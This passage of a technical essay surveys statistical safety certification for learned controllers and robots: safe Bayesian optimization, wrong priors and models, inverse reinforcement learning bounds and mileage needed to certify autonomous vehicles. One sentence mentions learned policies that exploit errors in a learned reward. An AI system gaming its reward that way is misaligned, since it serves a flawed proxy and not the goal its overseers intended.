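An engineer may know that changing a setting by 10% cannot change performance by more than a certain amount. It is hard to turn this knowledge into a bound on the norm, because the norm depends on the kernel and on the whole shape of the function. With the squared exponential kernel, a function whose value changes by 2 within a fifth of a length scale must have a norm of at least 10, or at least 20 if the change happens within a tenth of a length scale. These calculations give only lower bounds on the norm, so they cannot supply the upper bound that safety requires.

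Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that solves this. Some approximate the norm from the function's values at many points, but they need exact values and approach the norm from below. Others express it as a kind of energy that grows with rapid oscillations, which helps intuition but does not give the engineer a number. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can currently derive an upper limit on the norm from typical engineering knowledge.

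Guessing a limit on the norm is risky whether the guess is too low or too high. With a limit of 2.5 when the true norm was 10, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 13.4% of runs on the worst function. The average over all functions was 0.86%, within the permitted 1%, but a frequentist guarantee has to hold for each function separately. With a limit of 20, two-thirds of the runs never got started. Without some idea of the true norm, an engineer also can't tell whether a limit is generous.

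The kernel can also be wrong. In another test, the model's length scale was four times too long, which suits a smoother function than the real one. Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and 943 violations in 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The overall rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate, so at least one of these figures is wrong, but both are far above 1%.

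### A slope limit instead of a norm limit

Their own solution, *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization* (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check altogether. It assumes a known limit L on the slope of f and a known limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ \ge\ h .$$

The bound holds because the true performance at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L times the distance from x to x′. For example, if a drone's measured performance is 2, the noise is at most 0.1, the slope is at most 4 and the safety threshold is 0, then every setting within 0.475 of the tested one is safe. The guarantee has no failure probability δ because it always holds if the limits on noise and slope are correct.

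The Gaussian process still chooses which of the safe settings to try next. A wrong kernel or a small β may make the search inefficient, but not unsafe, and the engineer can adjust β during the search. In the experiments, LoSBO with β = 2 had no violations and the best final performance in the table, ahead of the SafeOpt version that was given the exact norm. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting, and they suspect that it explores poorly on some unusual functions.

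LoSBO is even more of a worst-case method than the frequentist version of SafeOpt, yet it was less conservative, because assuming the worst over functions with a limited slope left more room to explore than doing so over functions with a limited norm. However, the slope limit L used in the test was a good one, set 10% above a value calculated from the true function. The absence of violations therefore confirms the proof but doesn't show that an engineer could find L without knowing that function.

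Fiedler and colleagues suggest that she may be able to derive L from physics or a detailed simulator. She can't estimate it from flights at the start, because those flights would already have to be safe. The noise bound E can also be hard to set. If the noise is normally distributed, no finite E is correct, although the noise will rarely exceed a large one. In practice, a safe setting close to the threshold can produce a measurement below it and trigger a false alarm. Doubling E, as the experiments did, makes this less of a nuisance.

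### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown as well. They keep SafeOpt's band but estimate the norm during the search. Using the norm of the posterior mean directly as the estimate would make the band too narrow, because this norm, though it can be calculated exactly, approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate.

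PACSBO therefore corrects the estimate in two stages. A small neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, predicts the true norm from the norm of the posterior mean and from how densely the search has sampled. The algorithm then generates q random functions that fit the measurements, and accepts the prediction only if it is at least

$$\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^{q}\|\rho_j\| + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}},$$

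where the ρⱼ are the random functions and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest norms they can have. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the prediction stays too low after many random functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor. For an example function with a norm of 1, the required limit was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the average over q random functions is close to the average over infinitely many. Extending this to the true function f requires assuming that the random functions have, on average, a norm at least as large as that of f. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate this assumption, particularly very rough ones with few measurements. The recipe for the random functions thus acts as a prior, and if it produces functions that are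 too smooth, the limit on the norm will be too low. The theorem also covers only a single estimate of the norm, while the search makes a new one at every step. Tokmak and colleagues leave a safety proof for the complete algorithm to future work.

PACSBO reduces conservatism further by using separate norms for different regions. A controller may behave smoothly near the settings already tested and erratically where it becomes unstable, and a single norm covering both regions would widen the band everywhere. The algorithm estimates one norm for the region spanned by its tests, one for a region 10% larger, and one for the whole range.

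In simulation, on a function with a norm of 2, PACSBO explored faster than SafeOpt did with an assumed norm bound of 10. In a second simulation, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when its assumed bound was 0.4, which was far too low. PACSBO tried no unsafe settings, even though it started from an equally optimistic setup.

Tokmak and colleagues then tuned two settings of a controller that balances a real Furuta pendulum, which is hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The search ran for 15 samples without a failure. This shows that the method runs on hardware, but it is weak evidence of safety. Even if the samples had been independent and had the same failure probability, the exact 95% upper limit on that probability would be 18%. Other researchers learn the prior from earlier tasks or, as in conformal SafeOpt, adjust the band in response to its errors.

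### When the length scale is unknown too

PACSBO still assumes a kernel with a known length scale. Most users estimate it by choosing the value that makes the data most likely. With few measurements, long and short length scales may fit almost equally well. If the estimate is too long, the band will be too narrow away from the data.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, deal with this by putting a prior on the length scale as well. They calculate its posterior and find an interval, from ℓ′ to ℓ″, that contains it with probability 1 − δ. For a controller with one setting, their band uses the standard deviation for the shortest length scale, ℓ′, with the multiplier

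$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell''}{\ell'}}\left(\beta+\frac{2\|\mathbf y\|}{\sqrt\lambda}\right).$$

The β inside the brackets is the largest multiplier needed for any length scale in the interval. The other term allows for the distance between predictions made with different length scales. If the band for each length scale fails with probability at most ρ, the combined band holds with posterior probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

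The formula is very conservative. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4, the β inside the brackets is 6, and 20 measurements have a typical size of 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the multiplier is about 190. Capone and colleagues say the theoretical values are too high for practical use, and they tested their method with a multiplier of √2 (about 1.4) instead. They kept the shorter length scale, so the tests show how much that helps, but they don't test the guarantee.

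The table gives the percentage of test points that fell outside the band. The comparison methods used the same multiplier, with either the single most likely length scales or an average over the posterior.

| Data set | Training points | Capone and colleagues | Most likely length scales | Average over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Mauna Loa CO₂ levels | 50 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
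| Wine quality | 200 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |

If the model were correct, about 16% of function values would lie more than 1.4 standard deviations from the mean. By that measure, the usual approach was badly overconfident on the house prices and the robot arm. More data did not always help. With 10,000 training points from the robot arm, the most likely length scales still gave a violation rate of 97%. On the house prices, the rate for Capone and colleagues' own band rose from 19% to 35% when the training set grew from 50 points to 450.

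The table reports only violations, and a wider band always has fewer of them, so we can't tell from it how much tightness the method gives up. But in 100 simulations of a one-jointed robot arm, with 10 training points, the controller that used the method's band brought the tracking error down to its target, while controllers that used the other two bands did not.

Capone and colleagues see this as an argument for the Bayesian view, because a posterior over the length scales lets data rule out implausible ones. They know of no equally direct way for a frequentist to narrow the range. But the posterior also depends on the prior chosen for the length scales, and the guarantee still assumes that f is drawn from a Gaussian process with one of those length scales.

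Newer work still commonly fits the length scale by maximum likelihood. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) let a learning agent act only if their model predicts that a backup controller could still return the system to a safe region, with an error probability of at most εₜ at step t. They add up these probabilities to limit the total risk, and report no constraint violations on a set of control tasks. However, they fit the length scales by maximum likelihood, which Capone and colleagues found overconfident, and the safety guarantee applies only after the model is properly calibrated.

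## What happens when the prior or the model is wrong

A Bayesian certificate is reliable only if its prior gives enough weight to the truth and its model describes how the data arise. More data usually correct a bad prior, although the amount needed may be far beyond any test budget. If the model is wrong, the bound can be as wrong after a million runs as after a hundred.

### A prior that is too optimistic

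The tester's Beta(1, 700) prior counts as 700 clean runs that never took place. Suppose her robot actually fails on 0.8% of runs and she tests it 300 times. Her 95% limit depends on how many failures she sees.

| Failures in 300 runs | Probability | Her limit | Is 0.008 below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.0030 | No |
| 1 | 22% | 0.0047 | No |
| 2 | 26% | 0.0063 | No |
| 3 | 21% | 0.0077 | No |
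| 4 or more | 22% | 0.0091 or more | Yes |

The Bayesian limit is too low in 78% of test campaigns, so its coverage is 22% instead of 95%. The exact frequentist limit is at least 0.0099 after 300 runs, so it is always correct for this robot. Some of the Bayesian limits are only slightly too low, such as 0.0077, but a tester who sees no failures will certify a failure rate less than half the real one.

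This is consistent with the rule that a credible bound is correct often enough on average over its prior. The prior assigns a probability of only 0.36% to failure rates of 0.008 or more, so robots like this one hardly affect the average.

She would also have little reason to suspect her prior. Under that prior, two or more failures in 300 runs have a probability of 9%, so two failures would not alarm her. In 57% of campaigns she sees at most two failures and issues a limit that is too low. Four or more failures would look suspicious, since their probability under the prior is 0.8%, but with that many failures her limit is correct.

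Coverage recovers as she adds runs, but slowly.

| Runs | Expected failures | Coverage of the 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 300 | 2.4 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 55% |
| 3,000 | 24 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 800 | 93% |

The prior is equivalent to 700 runs without a failure, but in 700 real runs this robot would fail 5.6 times on average. The total number of failures is therefore always about 5.6 too low. Chance alone makes the number of failures vary by about 1.5 after 300 runs, 9 after 10,000 and 28 after 100,000, so the shortfall matters less as runs accumulate.

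### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

This recovery follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which requires independent data and a correct, smooth model with a fixed number of parameters. The true value θ must not lie at the edge of its possible range, and the prior must give some weight to the values around it. As the number of observations n grows, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution,

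$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\approx\; \mathcal N\!\Big(\hat\theta,\ \frac{1}{n\,I(\theta)}\Big),$$

where θ̂ is the value that makes the data most likely and I(θ) measures how much information one observation carries. The prior has dropped out of the formula. Over repeated data sets, θ̂ varies around the truth with the same variance, so a 95% credible bound ends up with 95% coverage.

The theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be. For rare failures, the number of failures matters, not the number of runs. If we divide every failure rate in the example by 1,000, the true rate becomes eight in a million and the prior is worth 700,000 clean runs. Coverage after 300,000 runs is again 22%, and reaching 93% takes 100 million runs. Someone certifying a very low failure rate will tend to need a prior of about that strength, and will have far fewer runs than the theorem requires.

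*CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (Lee, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) gives a simple case in which the prior still matters however much data is collected. Each observation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of h/√n, so the signal weakens as the sample grows. For any n, the whole data set provides as much information about h as a single measurement of h with a standard deviation of 1. Harris and Breheny's example also has this much information, and its 80% interval had 43% coverage two standard deviations from the centre of the prior. Here, coverage at that distance would remain 43% as n increased. Safety testing can work in much the same way. If a new robot fails one-tenth as often and engineers therefore run ten times as many tests, they will see about as many failures as before.

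Lee and colleagues also study regressions in which the number of unknown coefficients grows with the data and the signal stays weak. They draw the true coefficients from one distribution and let the statistician use a possibly different one as her prior. If the two match, her credible interval for a weighted sum of the coefficients has the right average coverage in the limit. If they differ, the average coverage converges to a value that depends on how the real spread of her errors compares with the spread she claims. By their formula, if the real spread is twice the claimed one, a 95% interval covers the truth only 67% of the time, and a larger sample doesn't correct this.

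An unknown function, such as a drone's performance at every controller setting, has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Dennis Cox and David Freedman showed in the 1990s that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem can fail even for simple models of this kind. A finite sample always leaves the function's fine details almost undetermined, so the posterior for those details is largely determined by the prior. This is one reason a badly chosen kernel can still give overconfident bands after thousands of measurements.

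### How far a change of prior can raise the error

A tester can say something about a wrong prior without waiting for more data, provided she knows roughly how wrong it might be. Let e(θ) be the probability that her bound is wrong when the truth is θ. Averaged over her prior ν, it is at most δ. Now suppose that the robots she certifies come from a different population ν′, and that its density is nowhere more than c times that of her prior. Then

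$$\int e(\theta)\,\nu'(\theta)\,d\theta \;=\; \int e(\theta)\,\frac{\nu'(\theta)}{\nu(\theta)}\,\nu(\theta)\,d\theta \;\le\; c\int e(\theta)\,\nu(\theta)\,d\theta \;\le\; c\,\delta .$$

Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, prove this bound for *pure exploration*, in which an agent chooses what to measure, decides when to stop, and recommends an answer. They train neural networks on tasks drawn from a prior, then freeze them. Changing the population of tasks therefore changes how often each task comes up, but not how well the networks do on it.

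The bound may not apply when robots are less safe than the prior implies, which is the case a tester worries about. Suppose she has the Beta(1, 700) prior, but her robots are better than she thinks and their failure rates follow Beta(1, 1400). The density ratio is never above 2, so at most 10% of her 95% limits are wrong. (After 300 runs each, the actual figure is under 1%.) If the robots are worse and follow Beta(1, 350), they fail only about twice as often on average as she expects. But the density ratio grows without limit at high failure rates, where her prior has almost no weight, so no finite c exists and the bound does not apply.

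Russo and colleagues give other versions that account for this. One adds the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tasks. This distance is 0.25 between Beta(1, 700) and Beta(1, 350), so the average error is at most 5% + 25% = 30%. The average error calculated directly for 300 runs is about 18%.

When a trained system keeps working despite a wrong prior, they think the best explanation is often that it handles most tasks well. If the average error is at most 5%, then tasks with an error above 20% can make up at most a quarter of the prior. The system stays fairly reliable as long as the real tasks mostly come from the other three-quarters. In one of their experiments, the agent had to find the peak copper concentration in parts of the United States not seen in training, and it met its 90% accuracy target.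 The new regions came from the same national survey as the training regions, so this is evidence about a mild shift.

### A wrong model of the data

If the likelihood is wrong, so that no parameter value makes the model correct, the posterior typically concentrates on the value whose predictions best match the data. It keeps narrowing as if the model were right, so the bound tightens without becoming more accurate.

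Methods without an explicit prior and likelihood can have the same problem. *Predictive Bayesian inference* needs only a rule for simulating future data from past data. The user simulates many long futures, calculates the quantity of interest in each, and treats the spread of the results as a posterior. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, show that the simulation rule entirely determines this spread. Even in very simple examples, the coverage of the resulting credible sets can be 100% or arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the problem. They conclude that the sets are calibrated only if the rule can reproduce the process that generated the data, and propose a check that compares simulated data with real data.

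### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Some safety problems depend on a model of human behaviour, which is especially hard to get right. Suppose a hospital robot learns to lift patients out of bed by watching a nurse. The nurse is implicitly following a reward function that nobody has written down, and *inverse reinforcement learning* infers it from what she does. Before using the robot, the hospital wants an upper limit on how much worse the robot's policy is than the best one, judged by that reward function.

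Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate such a limit with a model of how the demonstrator chooses. If the reward function is R, she picks action a in state s with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\,c\,Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\,c\,Q_R(s,b)}},$$

where Q_R(s, a) is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. (The c here has nothing to do with the density ratio.) At c = 0 she acts at random, and as c grows she approaches perfection. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of terrain, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. The calculation then has three steps:

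1. Draw several hundred reward functions from the posterior, starting from a uniform prior over the weights.
2. For each one, work out how much return the robot's policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses and take a high percentile, such as the 95th, moving a few places further up the list because the number of draws is limited.

With their settings there are 495 draws, and the limit is the 478th loss in order of size. The "95% confidence" they attach to it covers only the error from having 495 draws instead of infinitely many, not the risk that the posterior is wrong.

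The experiments used 200 random grid worlds with eight types of terrain and a demonstrator who always acted optimally. They compared the method with an older frequentist bound by Syed and Schapire, which relies on a Hoeffding-style inequality.

| Upper limit on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | How often correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the posterior | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
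| 99th percentile of the posterior | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

Brown and Niekum calculate that the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that their method gets from one. With as few demonstrations as they use, the older bound is useless because it is no tighter than the maximum possible loss. The rewards of any two squares differ by at most 1, so with their discount factor of 0.9 no policy can lose more than 10 in total.

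The exact figures need some care. For m demonstrations and k features, the older bound is

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}} .$$

This gives 142.59 if γ and δ are both 0.95, and 102 with the settings stated in the paper, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The gap is still very large with the paper's settings, and about 11,800 demonstrations would be enough to match the Bayesian limit.

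Most of the hundredfold gap between the Bayesian and frequentist limits seems to come from the loose inequality in the frequentist limit, not from the Bayesian model of the demonstrator. Brown and Niekum also tried a simple worst-case limit that compares how often the robot and the demonstrator encounter each feature and ignores sampling error. Their Bayesian limits were often only about four times tighter than that one. The tests also suited the Bayesian method, because the true rewards were drawn at random from the same distribution as the prior.

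The demonstrator model did help in a driving simulator, where the method correctly ranked three policies from one demonstration of safe driving. Its limits were 0.85 for a safe driver, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. Ranking by the worst-case limit put the safe driver last, because that driver stayed in the right-hand lane while the demonstrator changed lanes. Collisions are rare, so they affected the comparison less than lane choice did.

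### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

In another test, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. With values of c above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were still highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound. With c = 50, they were often below the true loss. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, so an engineer who followed their example could easily have got an invalid bound. Brown and Niekum leave the choice of c for a particular demonstrator to future work.

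A high c is dangerous because it can make the model underestimate how much the actions differ in value. Suppose the better of two actions is worth 0.5 more, and the demonstrator picks it 90% of the time and slips otherwise. With c = 50, the model predicts practically no slips for a gap that large, so a 10% slip rate fits only if the actions are almost equally good. The estimated gap is ln(9)/50, or 0.044. With a flat prior, the 95% upper limit on the gap is about 0.055 after 100 choices and 0.045 after 10,000. Both limits are far below the true gap of 0.5, and the extra data moved the limit slightly further from it.

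The older frequentist bound is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't rely on explaining individual actions. But it limits the robot's loss relative to the demonstrator, and if she is far from optimal, a robot that matches her will be too.

A later method from the same group learns from preferences instead. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), people or an automatic procedure say which of two demonstrations is better. The model assumes that the preference for demonstration j over i has probability

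$$\frac{e^{\beta R(j)}}{e^{\beta R(i)}+e^{\beta R(j)}},$$

where R is now the total reward of a demonstration and β plays the role of c. This avoids solving a planning problem for every candidate reward, so a laptop can draw 100,000 reward functions in five minutes, even for Atari games played from images. Brown and colleagues also present evidence that the resulting bounds help to detect policies that exploit errors in the learned reward.

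The stated goal is a lower bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for the demonstrator's true reward, which reads like a frequentist guarantee. A percentile of the posterior gives such a bound only if the preferences follow the formula with the right β and the reward is a weighted sum of features that a neural network has already learned. If the network has missed something people care about, no amount of extra preference data will add it to the posterior.

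### Dependent runs and changing conditions

Wrong models are a problem for frequentists too. Both the exact limit and the uniform-prior limit assume independent runs. Suppose a tester does ten sessions of 30 runs, and each session has a 2% chance of a bad equipment setup that makes every run fail. The true failure rate is 2%, but there is an 82% chance that all ten sessions go well, in which case both methods certify a rate below 1%. Their limits therefore cover the true rate only 18% of the time. If each session is counted as one trial, ten sessions without a failure give an upper limit of 26%.

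Milder dependence causes a smaller error, but more testing doesn't remove it. If the results within each session have a correlation of 0.1, then by the usual formula for clustered samples, 300 runs are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the tester's margin is about half as wide as it should be. If she keeps adding sessions of the same size, the coverage of her 95% limit settles near 80%. A Bayesian can add the variation between sessions to the model, but with only ten sessions the answer will depend heavily on the prior for that variation. A frequentist can treat each session as a single observation, which is safe if the sessions are independent but reduces the 300 runs to ten observations.

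A change in conditions can be even worse. Suppose a robot fails on 1% of runs in the laboratory and 2% in the customer's building. After 300 laboratory runs, the exact 95% limit is above the customer's failure rate about 80% of the time. After 3,000 runs, this happens less than 1% of the time, because the limit is now close to the laboratory's rate. The shirt-folding policy that stopped working when someone reorganised the lab is a real example of a change in conditions. Calculating a valid limit for the new arrangement from the old runs would have required an assumption about how much the reorganisation might change the failure rate.

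### Which guarantee a deployer needs

Even when the model is right, a deployer still has to decide whether to accept a bound that is correct only on average. The case for accepting it is strongest when a factory keeps accurate records and its robots each have their own faults. Average coverage is then a frequency that anyone can check by following the robots after they leave the factory. Russo and colleagues call the average guarantee the natural objective when the user knows which tasks are plausible.

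A frequentist certificate doesn't give the factory the share of certified robots that are faulty. In the delivery robot example, fewer than 5% of faulty robots pass the test of 14 clean runs. If nine robots in ten are sound, 0.6% of the certified ones are faulty, but if nine in ten are faulty, 31% of the certified ones are. The test and its guarantee are the same in both cases, so a buyer who wants to know this share also needs to know how common faults are among all the robots.

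The case for a Bayesian certificate is weaker when there is only one draw from the prior. Suppose a company installs the same controller in 10,000 robots. Statistically, the whole fleet is a single draw, so if the controller passes four clean runs, there is about a 4.5% chance that all 10,000 robots are faulty. If each robot instead had a different controller that passed four clean runs, about 4.5% of the robots would be faulty. The expected number of faulty robots is about 450 in both cases, but only the shared controller puts the whole fleet at risk at once.

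For a single system, the change-of-prior bound also doesn't help, because the "population" is one point and no finite c exists. The prior then represents the engineer's belief. She can reasonably use it for her own decisions, but a regulator or passenger who doesn't share it has little reason to accept a limit based on it.

Even when regulators have good records, a rule based on past submissions can change what developers submit. Suppose a regulator requires only four clean runs because one policy in ten used to be faulty, and developers respond by testing less themselves, until three in ten are faulty. The average error of the certificates then triples from 4.1% to 12.3%, the largest increase the density-ratio bound allows. The 14-run test would still stop more than 95% of faulty policies, although more would get through because more would be submitted.

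## Using only the prior beliefs one can defend: road tests of autonomous vehicles

A regulator who rejects a developer's complete prior might still accept part of it. The Beta(1, 700) prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, but an engineer could give good reasons for only one or two of those probabilities. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. Infinitely many priors are consistent with this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the safety claim. Any other consistent prior would give the same confidence or higher.

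Earlier versions of the method dealt with software such as nuclear protection systems and assumed that testing had produced no failures. In their 2019 paper on road testing, Zhao and colleagues extended it to autonomous vehicles, which sometimes fail.

### The least favourable prior

Let x be the unknown probability of a fatal crash per mile, and p the limit that the assessor wants to certify. Her partial belief is that, with probability θ, x is at most ε, an engineering goal stricter than p. She also accepts that x cannot be lower than a tiny value p_l, because even a car with a perfect driving system can have a tyre burst.

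Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favourable prior has only two points. The proof has three steps:

1. Divide any prior into the parts below ε, between ε and p, and above p. Replacing each part by a single well-chosen point leaves the posterior confidence unchanged.
2. The middle part supports the claim, but the assessor has said nothing about it. Moving its weight above p lowers the confidence, and leaves a weight of θ below ε and 1 − θ above p.
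3. Slide the lower point to where it makes the data least likely, and the upper point to where it makes them most likely.

After n miles without a fatality, the likelihood is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. The lower point therefore moves up to ε and the upper one moves down to p. The posterior confidence in the claim is

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\Big).$$

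*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the least favourable prior for the expected fatality rate differs from the least favourable prior for confidence in a limit on that rate. An assessor who uses the wrong one gets an answer that is too optimistic.

### How many miles without a fatality?

In 2013, human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, or one death per 92 million miles. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles are at least this safe, and its engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower.

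A widely cited study by the research institute RAND used the zero-failure frequentist bound, which requires 275 million miles (ln 20 / p). In the conservative Bayesian formula, c/(1 − c) is 19 and p − ε is 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, so the required mileage depends only on θ.

| Prior confidence θ that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.3 | 351 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
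| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | 0 |

The two methods require the same amount of driving when 19(1 − θ)/θ equals 20^0.99, or about 19.4, which gives θ ≈ 0.49. At θ = 0.95 the logarithm is zero and no driving is necessary. The certificate then rests entirely on prior belief, because a company that is 95% sure of meeting the stricter goal is already 95% sure of meeting the weaker limit.

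At θ = 0.9, the Bayesian calculation requires fewer miles but gives lower coverage. A vehicle very slightly worse than a human driver has a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a fatality, and a 5% chance of completing 275 million. The 47% chance is acceptable in the Bayesian calculation because it assumes that at most one vehicle in ten is that bad. The calculation is conservative about the shape of the prior, but it does not check the value of θ.

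No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than ε. Suppose the company's goal was a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and it tries to certify 1.00 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its stated belief is consistent with a prior that puts the whole 90% between those two values and nothing below them. The claim then starts with a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise. For claims only slightly weaker than ε, the required mileage is finite but very large. With θ = 0.9, the method needs more miles than the frequentist one whenever the claimed rate p is below about four-thirds of ε.

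### What one fatality does

After a fatality, the vehicles least likely to have produced the data are the nearly perfect ones. The lower point of the prior therefore jumps from ε to p_l, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵. One fatality multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by p_l/p, or about one in 11 million, and the company has to rebuild its confidence from almost nothing. With k fatalities, as long as the lower point stays at p_l, the mileage is approximately

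$$n \approx \frac{1}{p}\Big[\,k\ln\frac{p}{p_l}+\ln\!\Big(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\Big)\Big].$$

For the human-level limit with θ = 0.9, one fatality raises the requirement from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion. The exact frequentist requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million.

Most of the 1.56 billion miles comes from p_l, which has no effect on the result as long as the record is clean. Changing it to 10⁻¹² would lower the requirement to about 920 million miles. An assessor might accept either value without much thought, so she should examine p_l before the first fatality.

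Zhao and colleagues also consider 43 fatalities and a limit of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, which is 20% below the human rate. Their method requires 78.9 billion miles, while a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion. They also list a classical figure of 4.97 billion, but it is for an easier claim. By the usual normal approximation, it is the mileage needed to show that a vehicle whose fatality rate equals the limit beats the human rate. For the stricter claim that the rate is below the limit, an exact frequentist calculation again agrees with the uniform prior, at about 6.4 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues defend their much larger conservative figure as being in the interest of public safety.

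### When the miles are not independent

The formulas above treat each mile as an independent trial, but a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a run of failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor express her doubt about independence as a probability. Their model adds one parameter, the probability that the trial after a failure also fails. If this exceeds the overall failure probability, failures cluster. Let d be her prior probability that they do.

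The least favourable prior gives this weight to a system whose runs either all succeed or all fail, and which fails with a probability just above p. Such a system is very likely to produce a clean record of any length, so further clean miles do almost nothing to reduce the doubt. For small failure rates and d below 1 − θ, the confidence is approximately

$$c \approx \frac{\theta e^{-n\epsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\epsilon}+(1-\theta-d)\,e^{-np}+d}.$$

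In the road example with θ = 0.9, a doubt of 1% raises the requirement from 69 million miles to 82 million, and a doubt of 4% raises it to about 206 million. With a doubt of 5%, the confidence never reaches 95%.

Beyond a certain point, more miles without a fatality reduce the confidence. With a 1% doubt, it peaks just below 99% and falls to 91% after 20 billion such miles. A vehicle that exactly met the goal would probably have had a fatal crash or two by then, so a record with none starts to look suspicious. Salako and Zhao suggest, for example, that the tests may have been unrepresentatively easy or that failures may have gone undetected. A few real failures can rule out the all-or-nothing explanation and allow the confidence to approach 100%, though only after many more miles.

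In Salako and Zhao's example, after 100,000 clean tests with a goal of 10⁻⁵, the 99% limit on the failure probability was 0.000047 if the tests were certainly independent. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the limit was 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. If software is simple enough to contain no faults, ε can be zero, and clean tests then never reduce confidence. They don't think it is reasonable to hope for fault-free software in an autonomous vehicle.

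### Where θ could come from

Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest starting with the fraction of similar past systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation. The assessor would lower that fraction somewhat if she doubted the data and raise it after failure-free simulation. This approach is most promising for a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle without relying on machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

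A historical fraction is hard to obtain at this level of safety. Confirming by driving alone that one earlier vehicle met a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles. Any figure for θ must therefore come mostly from engineering arguments. Zhao and colleagues conceded in 2019 that nobody had worked out how to support prior beliefs strong enough for autonomous vehicles.

Safety engineers also have reservations about putting numbers on such arguments. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, call the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic". They say assessors will in many cases work qualitatively, listing reasons to doubt a claim and dealing with each until none seems significant. Their examples include hazards the argument missed, the assessor's personal bias and insufficient testing.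 All three can make θ too high, and the theorem does not correct for this.

In the table of mileages, lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the required driving, and raising it to 0.95 removes the requirement altogether. Probably no expert can tell these levels of confidence apart for an event that happens once in billions of miles. A company also has a financial interest in claiming a higher θ. A regulator could ask for the result at several values of θ, which would at least show how much the certificate depends on the company's opinion.

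### The miles driven so far

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost exactly the RAND mileage. Its vehicles had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo's safety page lists a total of 220.6 million at the end of March.

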